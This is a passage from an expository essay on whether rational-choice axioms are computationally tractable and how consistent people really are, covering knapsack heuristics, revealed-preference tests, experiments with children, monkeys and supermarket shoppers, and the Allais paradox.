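Hedda can also be sure of at least half of the best possible value, as long as each item fits in the bag on its own. If she goes through the items in the greedy order until one doesn't fit, that item and the ones before it are together worth at least as much as the best load, because they would more than fill the bag with the items worth most per kilogram. So either the earlier items or the one that didn't fit must be worth at least half of the best load, and Hedda takes something at least as valuable as either. In the first shop, the dish, the painting and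 the quilt are together worth $38, which is more than $30.

Someone who always found the best load would be as consistent as Greta and would earn at least as much as Hedda. Someone who can't do that may have to choose between the two sisters' methods, and should choose Hedda's if they want money.

### Shoppers

Gilboa and colleagues tell a story about John, who spends a little over $3 each morning on a latte and a newspaper and then takes public transport, which he dislikes. He tells Mary that he can't afford a car, even one that costs $99 a month. Mary replies that he could if he gave up the latte and the newspaper, and he buys the car. He already knew all the facts but had never considered giving up his morning purchases to pay for a car.

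An observer would see John buy different things at the same prices with the same income, and would have to conclude that he was indifferent between them, had changed his tastes or was inconsistent. If Mary had said nothing, he might have bought lattes for years without any inconsistency, because his choices conflicted only once he found something he liked better.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that when goods come in whole units, finding the best basket within a budget is "NP-complete", which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. This is true even in a simple case where a shopper wants gadgets that together make calls, send email, play music and so on, and each gadget does some of these things. No known method can always determine quickly whether she can get every function within her budget. But she can quickly check a suggested basket, as John did with Mary's.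 Gilboa and colleagues therefore expect households to copy one another's purchases even when nobody has new information about the goods.

They admit that the result depends on their assumption that the shopper has a formula for the utility of any basket. If she instead had a complete table of baskets and utilities, she could find the best basket by reading through the table, in a number of steps proportional to its length. The table would be absurdly long, so the formula is the more realistic assumption. They also think that utility maximisation describes a woman better when she is a student on $25,000 a year than when she later becomes a professor, because the student has few baskets left to compare after paying for rent and food.

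Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics*. They prove that limits on computation have no observable consequences for the theory of the consumer. If any utility function explains a list of purchases, so does one that is easy to maximise. A shorter article, *Complexity and economics* (2011), adds that this function is easy to maximise in every budget set, including those the shopper has not yet faced.

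A simple construction shows how this is possible. Suppose an observer has a record of fifty baskets that John bought before he met Mary. John spent all his money each time, and his purchases contain no circles like the one with the apples, plums and cherries. The observer can then list the baskets so that each is above every other basket John could have afforded on the day he bought it. A second shopper goes down this list, buys the first basket she can afford, and spends any change on more goods in a fixed order. On each of the fifty days she would have bought what John bought, because every basket higher on the list cost more than he had. She is consistent at all prices, for the same reason as Greta, and never has to check more than fifty baskets.

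The two results are compatible because they take different things as given. Gilboa and colleagues start with the shopper's utility function and ask whether she can maximise it, whereas Echenique and colleagues start with her purchases and let the observer choose a function that fits them. Their theorem would not have helped John decide what to buy, because he already had a goal of his own, which was to get a car.

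The observer's function may also be useless for prediction. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) point out in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* that functions made this way tend to be as long as the record itself and to fit its accidental details. If a shopper really did maximise an intractable function, an easy one could match her past purchases but could not keep predicting her future ones, because doing so would amount to solving the intractable problem quickly. Zadimoghaddam and Roth show that an observer can learn to predict her from a manageable number of purchases if her utility has a simple form, for example if each good is worth a fixed amount per unit and she can buy fractions of it. Every time she buys more tea than coffee, he learns that tea gives her at least as much value for money at that day's prices, and these comparisons gradually narrow the range of values she could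 place on one relative to the other.

Measuring inconsistency can be harder than avoiding it. An observer can quickly check whether a record of purchases contains a forbidden circle. But in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, Boodaghians and Vetta study a natural measure of a shopper's inconsistency, the smallest number of purchases that must be deleted to make the rest consistent, and finding that number is a hard problem in general.

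### Many risky decisions at once

Computation matters more in the economist Modibo Camara's *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), which models people who make many risky decisions together, such as investors who buy dozens of assets. Camara calls their choices rational if they maximise the expected value of a continuous utility function, and asks when rational choices are also tractable. He proves that when people treat a dollar from one asset like a dollar from any other, their choices can be both rational and tractable only if they amount to "narrow choice bracketing", which means making each decision as if the others did not exist. The utility function must then be a sum of separate parts, f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ). An investor who cares only about her total income must therefore be risk-neutral.

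Suppose an investor must buy one asset from each of sixty pairs and cares only that at least one of her purchases pays. Each possible future specifies which assets would pay. Finding the purchases most likely to succeed amounts to an NP-hard puzzle in logic, in which someone marks sixty statements true or false to satisfy as many conditions as possible. A typical condition is "the third is true or the eighth is false".

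When some decisions interact and others don't, Camara allows a looser kind of bracketing. A consumer's need for sunscreen and her need for a winter coat both depend on where she lives. She can plan each purchase separately for every possible town and then choose the town. This stays manageable as long as few decisions interact.

Bracketing can greatly reduce expected utility. Ines, an investor, values a total income of x dollars at √x. There are 100 equally likely futures and 98 firms, and each firm offers her a choice of two bonds. Its "solo" bond pays $1 in one future, a different one for each firm. Its "crowd" bond pays $1 in the last two futures, which are the same for every firm. Taking each firm separately, Ines would choose the crowd bond, because a 2% chance of a dollar is better than a 1% chance. But then she gets $98 with a probability of 0.02 and otherwise nothing, for an expected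 utility of 0.02 × √98, or about 0.20. With 98 solo bonds she would get $1 with a probability of 0.98, for an expected utility of 0.98. The example comes from a construction in Camara's proof, and the loss grows with the number of firms and futures. With 9,998 firms and 10,000 futures, the crowd bonds would give her about a fiftieth of the expected utility of the solo bonds.

Ines could do much better with a greedy rule. She takes the firms in order and counts only the bonds she has already chosen. She picks the first firm's crowd bond, which is worth 0.02. A second crowd bond would raise her expected utility to about 0.028, but a solo bond would raise it to 0.03, so she picks the solo bond from the second firm and every later one. She ends up with 0.99, the highest possible.

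Camara proves that for a large class of aims, including Ines's, a greedy rule of this kind achieves at least half of the best possible result. Tractable choices that satisfy the expected utility axioms guarantee only a share of that result that shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows. He calls this a trilemma, because a person can have any two of tractability, consistency with expected utility and a decent guarantee, but not all three.

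The trilemma depends on the continuity axiom, which has the weakest support from money pumps. Ines's greedy rule gives her first decision absolute priority over the second, the second over the third, and so on. The rule can be described by a ranking, much like Greta's, but it violates continuity. (Greta avoided this problem because her loads involved no risk.) Camara answers that a person can do better by running both the greedy rule and a bracketing rule and keeping whichever result is better. This never does worse than the bracketing rule and sometimes does better, but it violates the weak axiom, just as Hedda's method does. His answer proves that violating the weak axiom can improve results, but not that anyone must violate it to be sure of half.

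Many people do bracket. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Freeman, 2020) reports experiments on investing, sharing money and shopping in which 40–43% of subjects fitted narrow bracketing and at most 15% fitted considering all the decisions together. Computational hardness can hardly be the whole explanation, because Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1981 that many people bracket even two simple gambles, which take only simple arithmetic to combine.

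Camara reaches much stronger conclusions than Echenique and colleagues mainly because he considers more choices. His theory covers every choice between two lotteries, and these choices reveal a person's utilities. The same utilities must then explain what she does when she faces hundreds of decisions at once, so an observer can't substitute a more convenient utility function. The dealer's trick with Greta's two bags works the same way on a smaller scale.

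In *Tractable Choice*, Camara replies to the complaint that computer scientists worry too much about worst cases. Suppose a method solves 99% of problems in a minute but takes a year on the rest. A sensible person gives it a minute and, if it hasn't finished, settles for a reasonable choice. Camara agrees that this is sensible, but points out that the usual definition of rationality requires the best choice every time. He thinks these critics should relax that definition rather than the definition of tractability.

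### What "as if" can defend

Bossaerts and colleagues object to "as if" on the grounds that anyone who always matches the answer to a hard problem must have solved it. They are right when an economist writes down a particular intractable function and supposes that people maximise it in every case. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of "as if"-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018) examined the five most sensible readings of "as if" in cognitive science and concluded that none avoids the problem.

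However, Bossaerts and colleagues also conclude that Savage's axioms are implausible, which their argument doesn't establish. They assume that a person has a ranking before she chooses and must search for the option at the top. Greta has no such ranking. She uses a rule to decide what to take, and the theorist derives a ranking from her choices. She satisfies the axioms for ranking loads with almost no effort, so the existence of hard problems can't show that nobody satisfies them.

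Bossaerts and colleagues also argue that a complete ranking takes too many comparisons. Ten goods form 1,024 baskets, and they say that ranking these could take more than 102 million comparisons. That figure is the number of ways to rank ten things when ties are allowed. The baskets form 523,776 pairs, and sorting the baskets efficiently would take about 9,000 comparisons. Even these needn't be made in advance. A person with a tape measure can tell which of any two planks is longer without having compared all planks, and a simple rule for judging baskets works the same way.

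Some defenders claim only that people come close to maximising utility. Bossaerts and colleagues answer that for many hard problems even a good approximation is intractable. The knapsack problem is an exception, since fast methods can come within 1% of the best value. But coming close to the best value does not ensure that a person's choices come close to satisfying the axioms. Two different loads can both be within 1% of the best, and a person who takes one today and the other tomorrow from the same shop may be inconsistent.

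### How well people pack

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack problems on a computer. Each problem had 10 to 12 items, and people had two attempts at each problem, with up to four minutes per attempt. The screen added up the weights and values for them, and they earned more the closer they came to the highest possible total value.

People found the best load in 37.4% of attempts, and their average load was worth 97.4% of the best one. Filling the bag at random until nothing else fit would already have achieved 85.3%, so people closed about four fifths of the gap between random packing and the best load. They tried only 14 loads on average, out of about 1,400 possible full ones. Someone who tried as many loads at random would have found the best one about 10% of the time.

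Success depended heavily on the problem's difficulty, which Murawski and Bossaerts measured by how many items a person must choose by trial and error before the greedy rule can complete the best load. In Greta's shop the number is two, because she would have to pack both the painting and the quilt herself. People found the best load about 77% of the time when the number was zero and about 7% of the time when it was four. Their first few moves usually followed the greedy rule, and later they swapped items in and out. People who swapped several items at once did better on the harder problems.

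People also kept searching after the value of their loads had, on average, stopped rising. Murawski and Bossaerts think this violates the economic principle that people stop when further effort no longer brings any benefit. That seems too harsh, because participants can't know whether a swap will help until they try it, and even those who had found the best load appeared not to realise it. Most late swaps gained nothing, but that doesn't show it was foolish to try them.

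Surprisingly, people came closer to the best value on problems that fewer of them solved. With only eight problems, this may be partly chance, but it fits how knapsack problems work. A load worth 99% as much as the best one can have few items in common with it, so someone who has packed the lesser load may have to unpack most of the bag to do better.

Other experiments have found the same decline in success. According to Bossaerts and colleagues, the results agreed with an earlier study that used the same eight problems, and later researchers found a similar pattern when people had to meet a set of needs with as few choices as possible. In 2022, Juan Pablo Franco and colleagues, including Murawski and Bossaerts, reported that general measures of computational hardness predicted how well people did on knapsack problems, travelling-salesman problems and logic puzzles.

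All these experiments test problem-solving rather than consistency. The experimenters set the value of each item and paid people accordingly, so choosing a load worth 97% of the best could not be a matter of taste. A participant who always used Greta's rule would have scored badly on the hard problems even though her choices were consistent.

### Sums nobody has done

Having coherent beliefs is harder than ranking loads consistently. The laws of probability require a person to be certain of every truth of logic and mathematics, including those that nobody has worked out, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Greta can rank loads by her rule without knowing which is worth most. But if she knows the weights and prices, her beliefs are coherent only if she is certain which load that is.

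Savage raised the difficulty himself in a 1967 article, *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability*. He imagined someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To follow the theory fully, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Suppose instead she considers all ten digits equally likely and pays 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7. If the digit is 4, it could not have been anything else, so she loses her 10 cents whatever happens. Strictly speaking, she has accepted a Dutch book, yet her bet seems reasonable.

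The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a remedy the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He observed that a person can know one thing, know that it implies another, and still not know the second because she has never put the two together. John was in this position with his latte and his car. Hacking suggested that a theory of belief should treat something as possible until the person knows it is false. The woman may then give each digit a probability of one tenth until she does the sum, and doing the sum counts as learning.

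Hacking's proposal makes coherence achievable, but it also makes mistakes easier to excuse. A man who believes he owns seven pairs of socks and thirteen single socks might be coherent in Hacking's sense if he had never noticed that this means he has an odd number of socks. It is unclear how obvious an implication must be before he is at fault for missing it. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, limits the bookmaker instead of excusing the bettor. It describes a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims so that no trader with a fast strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. The method eventually learns to anticipate patterns in sums it has not yet done, though it is much too slow to use.

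### Counting the cost of thinking

Savage's remark about the cost of computing a digit suggests a different standard, which would judge a person by how well she uses the time and memory she has. Herbert Simon had argued since the 1950s that a definition of rational choice should take such limits into account. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed the idea as "resource-rational analysis", which they set out in a 2020 article of that name. On their account, a person should use the method m, among those her mind can carry out, that maximises

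expected value of the result of m − expected cost of using m.

Suppose Greta's rule takes 10 seconds, Hedda's takes 11, and checking every load takes 40. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every morning's stock is the same as the first. If a second is worth 10 cents, Greta's rule yields $23 − $1 = $22, Hedda's yields $22.90, and the full search is best at $26. If a second is worth 50 cents, the figures are $18, $18.50 and $10, so Hedda's rule is best. Hers is also the only one of the three that can violate the weak axiom when the stock changes, so using her time well may make a person inconsistent.

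Lieder and Griffiths use the approach to explain some well-known errors. People who estimate a number often start from one they already have in mind and adjust it too little. Each adjustment takes time and improves the estimate by less than the one before, so it can make sense to stop early and accept some error.

One objection is that finding the best method may be harder than solving the original problem. Bossaerts and colleagues complain that many models of how people divide their mental effort are themselves intractable. If a person must choose her method optimally, she also needs a method for choosing methods, then another for choosing that one, and so on. The economist Barton Lipman examined this regress in a 1991 article that *Decisions over Sequences* cites.

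Defenders can reply that she doesn't have to choose her method. She may have learned it from her mother or arrived at it by trial and error, and the psychologist works out afterwards that it suits her circumstances. This stops the regress, but it is another "as if" claim, and the psychologist still has to explain how she got such a good method. He also has to measure the cost of thinking separately from the choices he wants to explain. If he were free to set that cost at any figure, he could call Greta's rule optimal too, by supposing that the extra second Hedda spends is worth more than a dollar.

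## How consistent are people, and do consistent people believe and choose better?

People who pack a knapsack badly may still choose consistently, but few people are perfectly consistent. Economists test consistency by giving someone a series of budgets and looking for circles among the choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain 22 budgets each, and 72% of them contradicted themselves at least once. Many such contradictions involve tiny sums, so economists also measure how serious a person's inconsistencies are.

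### Measuring inconsistency

The usual measure is an efficiency index that Sydney Afriat proposed in 1972. Take the shopper whose two baskets of bread and cheese violated the weak axiom. She spent 10 each week, when the other basket would have cost 8. Normally an economist says that she rejected a basket if it cost no more than she spent. Afriat's idea was to say so only if the basket cost no more than some fraction e of what she spent, that is, if

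pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ e pᵢ·xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the basket she bought at prices pᵢ and xⱼ is the other one. At e = 0.9 she still contradicts herself, because both rejected baskets cost 8 and the limit is 9. At e = 0.8 both baskets cost exactly the limit, and the generalised axiom allows ties. Her index is the largest e that leaves no forbidden circle, which is 0.8. A shopper with no conflicts scores 1.

Economists often report that someone who scores 0.8 on the critical cost efficiency index wastes 20% of her income. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that "waste" implies she could have had the same benefit for less, and since no utility function fits her choices, it is unclear what the benefit is. Nor does the 20% measure how much money she could have saved on the same purchases. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on each of two days. On the first day, the second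 day's basket would have cost $5, and on the second day, the first day's basket would have cost $8. Her index is 0.8 because her choices stop contradicting each other once we ignore alternatives that cost $8 or more. But if she had bought each basket on the other day, she would have paid $13 instead of $20, a saving of 35%. Echenique prefers a more careful reading by Matthew Polisson and John Quah, in which a score of 0.8 means that, under some utility function, she never missed a better basket costing 80% or less of what she paid.

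The index can also give the same score to people who differ a great deal. In another of Echenique's examples, Alice spends 90% of her money on one good for nine days and 90% on a second good on the tenth. Bob also spends 90% on one good each day, but alternates between the two. They face the same prices, and both score 0.8, though Alice seems much more consistent. Counting the days that must be deleted to make each record consistent would distinguish them, because Alice's requires deleting only one of the ten and Bob's requires deleting five.

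Boodaghians and Vetta show that this count is easy to compute when there are two goods but intractable with three. He and Hu (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability*, find a similar divide for surveys in which people answer the same questions several times under different constraints. A computer can quickly check whether all of someone's answers fit one ranking, but finding the largest set of answers that do is intractable. The choice of measure seems to matter less in practice than in these examples. Chen and colleagues calculated four indices for the customers they studied, and the average correlation between the indices was about 0.8.

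### Could a random chooser pass?

A high consistency score is only impressive if a careless person would have scored lower. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that random behaviour can easily look rational. Suppose many shoppers have $10 each and divide it between bread and cheese at random. On average they spend $5 each on bread, which buys five loaves when a loaf costs $1 and two and a half when it costs $2. Demand falls as the price rises, as textbooks predict, even though none of these shoppers has any preferences. Becker thought this was good news for economists, because their predictions about markets could hold even if customers were irrational. It also means that a fall in demand when the price rises is not evidence that customers are consistent.

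Random shoppers can satisfy the revealed preference axioms too. If the shopper in the bread-and-cheese example can buy fractions of a loaf and picks a point on her budget at random each week, she contradicts herself only if each week's basket would have cost less than 10 in the other week. In the first week, she can buy anything from zero to ten loaves, and her basket meets this condition only if she buys fewer than 3⅓, which has a probability of one third. The same calculation applies to cheese in the second week, so the probability of a contradiction is ⅓ × ⅓, or one ninth, and she passes eight times out of nine. If prices had stayed the same and she had had more money in the second week, she would always have passed.

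In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed checking for this by simulating people who choose at random from the same budgets as the real subjects. The test's power is the share of simulated choosers who fail it. More budgets give more power, as long as they cross one another. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, found that about 92% of random choosers failed with 20 budgets and more than 99.9% failed with 40. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, only 1.5% of random choosers had an efficiency index above 0.9, while the real customers averaged 0.941.

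National spending surveys are harder to use because they usually question different households each year. Suppose that 60% of shoppers in the first week buy a basket that would have cost less in the second week, and 60% of a different group in the second week buy one that would have cost less in the first. If both groups have the same mix of tastes, at least 20% of people would do both, so some of them must be inconsistent. But if the two shares add up to 100% or less, a population of perfectly consistent shoppers could have produced them. Shoppers choosing at random would pass this test easily, because only a third would buy such a basket in each week. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2018) extends the test to many budgets and five kinds of goods, which makes it harder to pass. British household spending did not quite fit a population of consistent consumers,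 but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

### Students, children and monkeys

Generous choices can be consistent, though some people are tempted to call them irrational when they see students give away money in experiments. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether students' gifts fit a stable ranking. They had 176 students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner, at least eight times each. The price of giving varied, so a token might be worth one point to the student who kept it but two or three to the partner. They report that over 98% of the students chose consistently, allowing for very small violations. Some students kept everything, some divided the points equally, and others gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. All three habits are consistent, so a test of consistency does not distinguish selfish people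 from generous ones.

In 2001 William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry published *GARP for Kids*, a similar experiment with children. Children aged about 7 and 11, and undergraduates, each made 11 choices between combinations of crisps and fruit juice. About a quarter of the 7-year-olds had no violations of GARP, compared with just over 60% of the 11-year-olds and about 65% of the undergraduates. All three groups did better than random choosers.

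Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos tested in 2006 whether capuchin monkeys choose consistently. They taught the monkeys to exchange metal tokens for food, and let them divide a budget of tokens between two foods, such as apple and jelly. Then they halved the price of one food and cut the budget so that a monkey could only just afford its old purchases. A consistent monkey should not buy less of the cheaper food, because it could have afforded any such combination before the change and chose a different one. The monkeys bought more of the cheaper food.

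One price change is a weak test of consistency. If a monkey had bought six pieces of each food with 12 tokens, it would have nine tokens after the change, and would fail only by spending fewer than three of them on the cheaper food. A monkey that divided its tokens at random would pass about two times in three. But the researchers observed the monkeys over repeated sessions, so they are unlikely to have passed by luck.

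The same monkeys did worse when the researchers offered them gambles. One trader showed a monkey one piece of apple and half the time added a second. Another showed two pieces and half the time took one away. Both traders gave one or two pieces with equal probability, but the monkeys chose the first trader about 70% of the time.

These tests require very little of the chooser. A child choosing between bundles of crisps and juice can see all the options, already knows how both taste, and has to keep the same tastes for only a few minutes. The child doesn't need to judge evidence or solve a problem. Most 7-year-olds still failed, so consistency is not automatic. But 11-year-olds did about as well as undergraduates, which suggests that choosing snacks consistently doesn't require what people learn about evidence and problem-solving between age 11 and university.

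Language models offer a similar case. In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model far weaker than current ones, to make budget decisions about investing, saving, sharing and buying food. Its choices were more consistent than those of a human comparison group, but became less consistent when the researchers worded the prices differently. GPT-3.5 was also well known for confidently stating falsehoods, which no budget test would reveal.

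### Consistency and wealth

Consistency might still be a sign that people make good decisions in general. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) used it as a measure of this ability and compared it with people's wealth.

Researchers recruited 1,182 adults from a representative panel of the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each made 25 choices online, dividing points between two accounts. A point in one account usually cost more than a point in the other, and only one account, chosen at random with equal odds, would pay out. The average efficiency index was 0.881. Younger, richer and better-educated people scored higher, and the largest gap, about five percentage points, was between young and old.

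Choi and colleagues compared household wealth with the score of the person who managed the money in 517 households. Among households with similar incomes, education and occupations, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more wealth, and other methods of calculation gave figures between 15% and 19%. The link hardly changed when they also accounted for earlier income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live.

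Consistency in the experiment can't itself be the cause of wealth, because the task only involves dividing points between two accounts. Choi and colleagues believe that a general ability to make decisions produces both the consistency and the wealth. That is plausible, but people with savings to manage may also get more practice at problems of this kind. Consistency scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, so the ability is not just intelligence as a short test measures it.

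A perfect score did not guarantee sensible choices, even within the experiment. Someone who put all her points into the blue account every time would be perfectly consistent, because she would be maximising the number of blue points. But in some rounds she could have had either 50 blue points or 100 red ones. Both accounts were equally likely to pay, so by choosing blue she would be taking an even chance of 50 points over an even chance of 100. About 2.5% of subjects almost always chose the same account.

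Choi and colleagues designed a stricter score to catch such mistakes. For every choice, they added its mirror image, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. A person who cares only about money should not mind which account is which, so the original choices and the mirror images should fit one ranking. The average score dropped from 0.881 to 0.733. Although the stricter score falls when people throw money away, it added almost nothing to the prediction of wealth once the ordinary score was known. They suspect that it measures the same ability with more noise.

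Later researchers have linked consistency scores to education, income and expensive borrowing. The best evidence about causes comes from Malawi, where Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues (2018) studied a programme that helped randomly selected girls stay at secondary school. Girls in the programme got more schooling and, several years later, made more consistent choices. This suggests that consistency is partly a skill people can learn.

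Other researchers doubt that the scores measure a stable trait. Nitsch and colleagues divided each Dutch subject's choices into two halves and compared the scores. The reliability was 0.50, where 1 would mean that people ranked the same in both halves, and it was between 0.18 and 0.48 in four other published data sets. They also had their own subjects share money with a best friend and then repeat the whole task, and the two sets of scores agreed only poorly to moderately. They think the main reason is that people's scores differ so little. When nearly everyone has a consistency score close to 1, a slip or two can move someone from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

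Noise in a measure usually weakens a correlation rather than creating one, so unreliable scores don't explain the Dutch result. They do make a single score weak evidence about an individual, and the 18% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 517 households.

Chen and colleagues found a more serious problem when they compared their 1,055 customers' choices in a budget experiment with the same people's spending on meat and vegetables over 24 months. The customers who were most consistent in one setting were no more likely to be consistent in the other, even though the average efficiency index was almost the same in both, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. If consistency in an experiment reflects a general ability to decide well, that ability should also show up in the weekly shopping.

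In a second experiment, with 302 people, scores for investing, sharing and buying food had correlations between 0.25 and 0.41. Even within the supermarket, the same people's scores in different periods had correlations below 0.2. Chen and colleagues conclude that consistency may be several skills rather than one.

The supermarket scores may also be weaker evidence about preferences than they seem. Chen and colleagues took the share of money that each customer spent on meat each month, shuffled the shares among the months 10,000 times, and recalculated the index. In the experiment, 77% of people scored higher than at least 95% of the shuffled versions of their own choices, compared with only 23% in the supermarket. Most supermarket customers probably scored well because they divided their money in similar proportions every month, which looks fairly consistent in any order. Seasons and discounts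 also affected the supermarket scores, so customers may have had good reasons for some of the apparent inconsistency.

### Consistent beliefs and accurate beliefs

Wealth depends on luck and income as well as on good decisions, so accuracy is a more direct test of whether coherent people have better beliefs. For *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016), an interviewer at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association questioned 133 men, 92% of them economists, about the PSA blood test for prostate cancer.

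The interviewer told them that about 5% of men in their fifties test positive when first screened and that 2.5% have the cancer. He then asked for two probabilities: that a man with a positive test has cancer, and that a man with cancer tests positive. By Bayes' rule,

P(cancer | positive) / P(positive | cancer) = P(cancer) / P(positive) = 2.5/5 = ½.

The first answer should therefore be half the second. Answers of 30% and 60% were coherent, and so were 2% and 4%. Only 24 respondents got the ratio exactly right. Another 36 thought that a man with a positive test was more likely than not to have cancer, but on these figures at most half of the men who test positive can have it.

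To measure accuracy, Berg and colleagues asked respondents to estimate an American man's lifetime chances of being diagnosed with prostate cancer and of dying from it. The published figures were 17.7% and 2.8%. Among the 125 men with complete answers, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was almost exactly zero, and the two least accurate men were both perfectly coherent. Coherent men were no more or less likely than the others to have taken the test.

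The survey was large enough to detect a moderate correlation, so the result is not just due to a small sample. But the two measures concerned different questions. An economist could show coherence by doing arithmetic with the figures he had just heard, while accuracy about lifetime risks required him to have read about prostate cancer, so it is no surprise that coherence on the first did not bring accuracy on the second. On any single set of questions the two are connected, because completely accurate beliefs must be coherent. For example, the published answers to the interviewer's first two questions, 34% and 68%, are in exactly the ratio that coherence requires.

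De Finetti proved a stronger connection: for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total squared error whatever happens. Statisticians often score forecasts this way, counting whatever happens as 1 and whatever doesn't as 0. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5, which is incoherent because the two add up to more than 1. Her error is 0.3² + 0.5², or 0.34, if it rains and 0.7² + 0.5², or 0.74, if it stays dry. If she takes 0.1 from each forecast, the resulting 0.6 and 0.4 are coherent, and her error falls to 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it doesn't.

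But the improvement is small, and it doesn't make her more accurate than other people. On a dry day, a coherent colleague who had given rain a probability of 0.9 would have an error of 1.62, more than twice hers.

Christopher Karvetski and colleagues used coherence to improve group estimates in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013). They asked people for the probabilities of several logically related statements, adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, and averaged the group's adjusted answers, giving more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment. The weighted averages were up to 30% more accurate than simple averages.

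The likely explanation for the apparent conflict with the survey of economists is that people who know nothing about a question often answer "fifty-fifty". Someone who gives a 50% chance to each of three candidates for one seat is incoherent because she doesn't know the candidates. Giving her less weight reduces the effect of guessing on the average. Coherence can therefore help to identify knowledgeable people when the questions are chosen to expose guessing, but it would not expose someone with a detailed, mistaken theory.

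### What inconsistency costs

Coherence would matter, whether or not it went with accuracy, if incoherent people kept losing money. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched the research literature for evidence that they do. None of the 107 articles they found on money pumps and circular preferences described a real person being repeatedly exploited. They also asked the roughly 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for examples of incoherence that made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, and only one of the new ones seemed worth examining further.

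Preference reversals provided the most evidence. In a typical case, a woman prefers lottery ticket A, which is likely to win a small prize, to ticket B, which has a small chance of winning a large one. Yet she values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, let her exchange it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving her with no ticket and $2 less. Of 1,036 articles on such inconsistencies, only four tested whether they left people worse off. In one, reversals fell from a third of the subjects' choices to fewer than 5% after nine rounds with a trader. In another, three trades reduced the number of reversals in one group from 55 to one.

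Arkes and colleagues take this as evidence that people soon learn to avoid such losses. That seems right, but the subjects learned because they were losing money. The experiments show that inconsistency loses people money when someone exploits it, but they don't show how often that happens outside a laboratory. Arkes and colleagues also warn that a lack of evidence of harm doesn't show that inconsistency is harmless, since many researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to look for. The searches they describe also did not cover work on revealed preference, such as the Dutch study of wealth.

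Nathan Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson gave more than 800 people 72 problems about money. Those who violated expected utility theory and chose inconsistently over time earned more on average, even after adjusting for attitudes to risk, household income and success at school. This result counts against the assumption that inconsistency must be harmful, though a single experiment cannot show that inconsistency is generally profitable.

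False beliefs can do far more harm, however coherent they are. Someone who gives a 99% probability to the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% to the claim that it does, is coherent. Someone who gives 99.9% to the claim that it does and 1% to the claim that it does not is incoherent, because the two add up to more than 100%, but is much closer to the truth. In South Africa, Thabo Mbeki's government held a view like the coherent one and delayed antiretroviral treatment. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that the delay led to about 330,000 deaths.

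## Which famous findings of irrationality break the axioms?

Popular lists of human irrationality usually mix false beliefs with inconsistent choices, which are a different fault. Most entries come from psychology experiments run since the early 1970s. According to *Rationality and Psychology*, many people thought the results had "bleak implications" for human rationality. Some of the experiments show people breaking the axioms, while others show people reasoning badly in ways the axioms allow. In one famous case, the people whom researchers had accused of an illusion were largely right.

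In *Towards a Unified Behavioral Science*, the economist Herbert Gintis (2006) defends the rational actor model against nearly all of these findings. He usually accepts that people behave as the experimenters report, but argues that this behaviour does not refute the model. His reasons vary by experiment, and some are much better than others.

### Allais's lotteries

Maurice Allais published his challenge to the independence axiom in 1953. In a common version, someone chooses between lotteries A and B, and then separately between C and D. After each choice she draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

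| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, which makes them rich for certain, and D, which offers five times as much as C with a 10% chance of winning instead of 11%. No utility function explains both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, preferring A to B means that

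u($1m) > 0.89 u($1m) + 0.10 u($5m),

so 0.11 u($1m) is greater than 0.10 u($5m). Preferring D to C means that it is smaller. Tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so by the independence axiom they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets A is identical to C, and B to D.

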